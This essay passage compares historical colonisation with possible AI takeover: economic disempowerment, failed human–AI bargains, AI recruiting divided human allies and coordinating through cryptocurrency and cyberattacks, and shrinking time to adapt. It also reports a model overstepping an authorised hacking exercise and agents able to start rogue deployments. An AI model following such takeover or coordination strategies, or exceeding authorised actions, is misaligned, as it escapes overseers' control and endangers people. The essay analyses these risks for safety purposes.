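Hoffman argues that rivalry among states improved Europe's guns, and this rivalry also has a counterpart in AI. AI companies compete constantly, spend enormous sums and work on a technology with plenty of room to improve. Cotra says they learn from each other mainly through published papers and safety reports, because sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult. This competition and learning help explain why AI improves so quickly, but not whether AI systems or their owners will gain from it.

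### Rulers who do not need workers

Colonial rulers had less reason to keep people alive where they did not need those people's labour. AI could remove the need for human labour everywhere at once.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares economies that rely on AI labor to states that live on oil. A government funded by oil needs few productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to the public. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments everywhere could likewise grow rich without investing in people.

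*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond work. States depend on soldiers and taxpayers, companies on employees and customers, and culture on people to make it and pass it on. This dependence has helped keep all of them roughly in line with what people want. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence in one area after another, without an invasion or any single decision that anyone would recognise as surrender. Losing income would also make it harder for people to defend the political rights they would need to get it back. Acemoglu and colleagues described a similar loop, in which wealth and political power reinforce each other.

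Norway doesn't fit the comparison with oil well. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Democracies also spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly do not work, because pensioners vote. Rules can outlast the conditions that produced them, so people who were no longer useful might still keep their rights.

But those rules have so far operated in states that still needed most of their citizens. A government that could police its streets and fight its wars with machines would have less to fear from angry voters, and nobody has seen how long a democracy would last under those conditions. Being useful as workers never reliably protected people either. Māori on the Chatham Islands profited from Moriori slaves and still stopped them from having children.

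Some economists would add that human labour need not become worthless. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI systems where their advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. This argument is sound, but it implies only that people could earn something. Their earnings might not be enough to live on, especially if AI systems or their owners outbid them for land and energy.

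This cause could operate just as well if AI systems had no hostile aims and did exactly what their owners wanted, in which case the danger to most people would come from other people.

### Bargaining with a growing power

If AI systems did have aims of their own, people might try to reach an agreement with them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein studies when this would fail. He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's model of war, in which fighting destroys things that both sides could have shared.

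Suppose people and an AI system dispute resources worth 100. The AI system has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 20 to the AI system (30 − 10) and 60 to people (70 − 10). Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gave the AI system between 20 and 40.

Goldstein thinks such bargains would often fail, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If the AI system believed it had a 60 percent chance of winning, it would want at least 50 percent, while people would still offer no more than 40. A war between them would be new to both sides and fought with new weapons, so they could easily disagree this much.

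A change in power causes a different problem. Suppose everyone knows that the AI system's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 80 percent next year. It could then insist on at least 70, leaving people no more than 30. People can expect 60 by fighting now, so they have a reason to attack even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal. The AI system could promise never to use its future strength, but people could not hold it to that promise.

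The Treaty of Waitangi shows why such a promise offers little protection. In 1840 the British Crown promised Māori that they could keep their land, but by about 1860 settlers outnumbered them, and land confiscations soon followed.

Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to have trouble agreeing on limits to a war. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and prisoners because each side has cities and soldiers to protect, but AI systems may have neither.

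He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, and building AI systems that judge evidence more like people do. These measures would make agreement easier without much sacrifice. Proposals to give AI systems their own territory or a part in democratic politics are riskier. For example, if each copy of an AI system had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win the election.

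The model covers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein says it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills, because a far stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting. The stronger party might instead leave the weaker one alone, as people mostly do with plankton, but that possibility offers little protection if both want the same resources. Many settlers in Australia had no quarrel with Aboriginal people and just wanted the land for sheep.

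### Divided opponents

The particular feuds that gave Europeans their local allies were accidents, but such divisions are common. Governments, companies and political parties today all have rivals they would like to beat, and an AI system could offer to help them with money, information or military support. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might also promise their helpers better treatment later.

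AI systems have some of the skills a recruiter needs. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people in a short exchange. But persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an official to betray a government, and the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because he offered a chance to beat the Aztecs.

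For that reason, an AI's ability to persuade people may matter less than its usefulness to them. The most likely recruits would be people who thought they were using AI against a rival, and who gave it more access and authority each time it helped them. Mir Jafar thought he was using the East India Company in a similar way.

The best objection is that people might be able to set AI systems against each other. Systems from different companies could have different aims, and one might report another's plans or help to stop it. But the Spaniards fought one another in Mexico and Peru, and this did not save the people they were conquering. AI systems may also find it easier to cooperate than the Spaniards did. Goldstein suggests that they could pool money through cryptocurrencies, hold online votes and use cyberattacks to punish members that broke an agreement. Nobody has shown that they would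 do this, and it is at least as plausible that systems with different owners would stay divided.

### Time to adapt

How long a people had to adapt depended on which newcomers arrived first and whether they came to trade or to conquer. Claire Zabel compares Mexico, New Zealand and Australia in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* and draws lessons for anyone who meets a stronger power. It helps to adopt the newcomer's technology quickly, stay united, learn how the newcomer thinks, have something to trade, and show that a fight would bring the newcomer heavy losses.

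Zabel is more cautious about open resistance. A show of strength can get the other side to negotiate, but Zabel thinks Aboriginal resistance in Tasmania contributed to the reprisals that nearly destroyed the Tasmanians. Allying early with the stronger party worked fairly well for Tlaxcala, whose people got exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. When a reader suggested that this had been the sensible choice for everyone, Zabel replied that the Aztecs could hardly have known what the Spaniards wanted, and even in hindsight Zabel finds it hard to say what Moctezuma should have done.

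Most of these lessons apply to AI, but quick adoption has a drawback that it did not have for Māori, whose muskets worked for whoever held them. A government that adopts AI to keep up with AI has to trust the systems it is worried about, or at least the companies that supply them. It may need AI to check other AI, which works only if the systems do not share the same faults.

People have had far more warning about AI than the Incas had about the Spanish. They can study AI systems in detail and slow their development, whereas the Incas could not postpone Pizarro's arrival. By Cotra's account, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents.

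But the time available could shrink if AI speeds up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for this danger. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its case that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. Māori kept up partly because muskets changed little between one ship and the next. Keeping up with a technology that changed every few months would be much harder.

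### People build the newcomer

People have powers over AI that the Aztecs did not have over Cortés. They choose its training, can test its behaviour before releasing it, own the machines it runs on, and can pass laws to govern it before any contest begins. Zabel notes that a weaker people does better when the stronger one is peaceful and tolerant of other cultures. AI developers can at least try to give their systems such values, which no colonised people could do with its colonisers.

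This difference affects every cause on the list. An AI system that had only its owners' goals would have no reason to recruit allies against them or break a bargain. If owners had complete control, the conquistadors would be a poor guide to AI takeover, though a small group of owners could still use AI to dominate everyone else.

Control over AI is not complete, however. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave one of Anthropic's models a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The people running the test had not authorised these actions, though they were far from a bid for power. METR has also reported that AI agents inside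 AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment".

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems having aims their makers did not intend) from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

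Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, so better evidence of control may exist. Their reason for agreeing is still important. If people are safe mainly because AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, that protection will shrink as the systems improve. Fever similarly protected much of tropical Africa from conquest until Europeans had better medicine and stronger reasons to come. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, so people may not know when the protection has gone.

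A few companies, rather than people collectively, own the strongest AI systems, and a few governments are in a position to regulate them. Someone who neither works for those companies nor votes in those countries has little more say over how AI develops than a villager in Bengal had over the East India Company. Writing the rules first is therefore an advantage only for the people who take part in writing them.

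### Verdicts

The verdicts in the table concern whether each mechanism could operate again, not how likely a disaster is.

| Cause | What it depended on | Possible AI counterpart | Best objection | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Long separation of peoples | A pandemic made with AI's help | Someone would have to make and release it | No; a separate risk |
| Domesticates and axes | Surviving species, shape of continents | Early access to chips and power | Favours some people over others, not AI over people | Hardly |
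| Population and shared learning | Size of landmasses | Hundreds of millions of copies | Copies may think alike, and owners can limit them | Yes, strength unknown |
| Rivalry among states | Europe's political division | Competition among AI companies | Explains fast progress, not who gains | Yes, for the pace |
| Rulers' need for labour | Native population, settlers' health | Owners of AI who need few workers | Democracies support many people who do not work | Yes, even if AI obeys its owners |
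| Failed bargains | Arrival of more settlers | Deals with AI systems that keep growing stronger | People may be able to slow that growth | Yes, if AI has its own aims |
| Divided opponents | Local feuds | People who use AI against their rivals | AI systems may be divided too | Yes, the closest match |
| Little time to adapt | Who arrived first, and why | AI that improves faster than people respond | People have had warning and can slow development | Partly |
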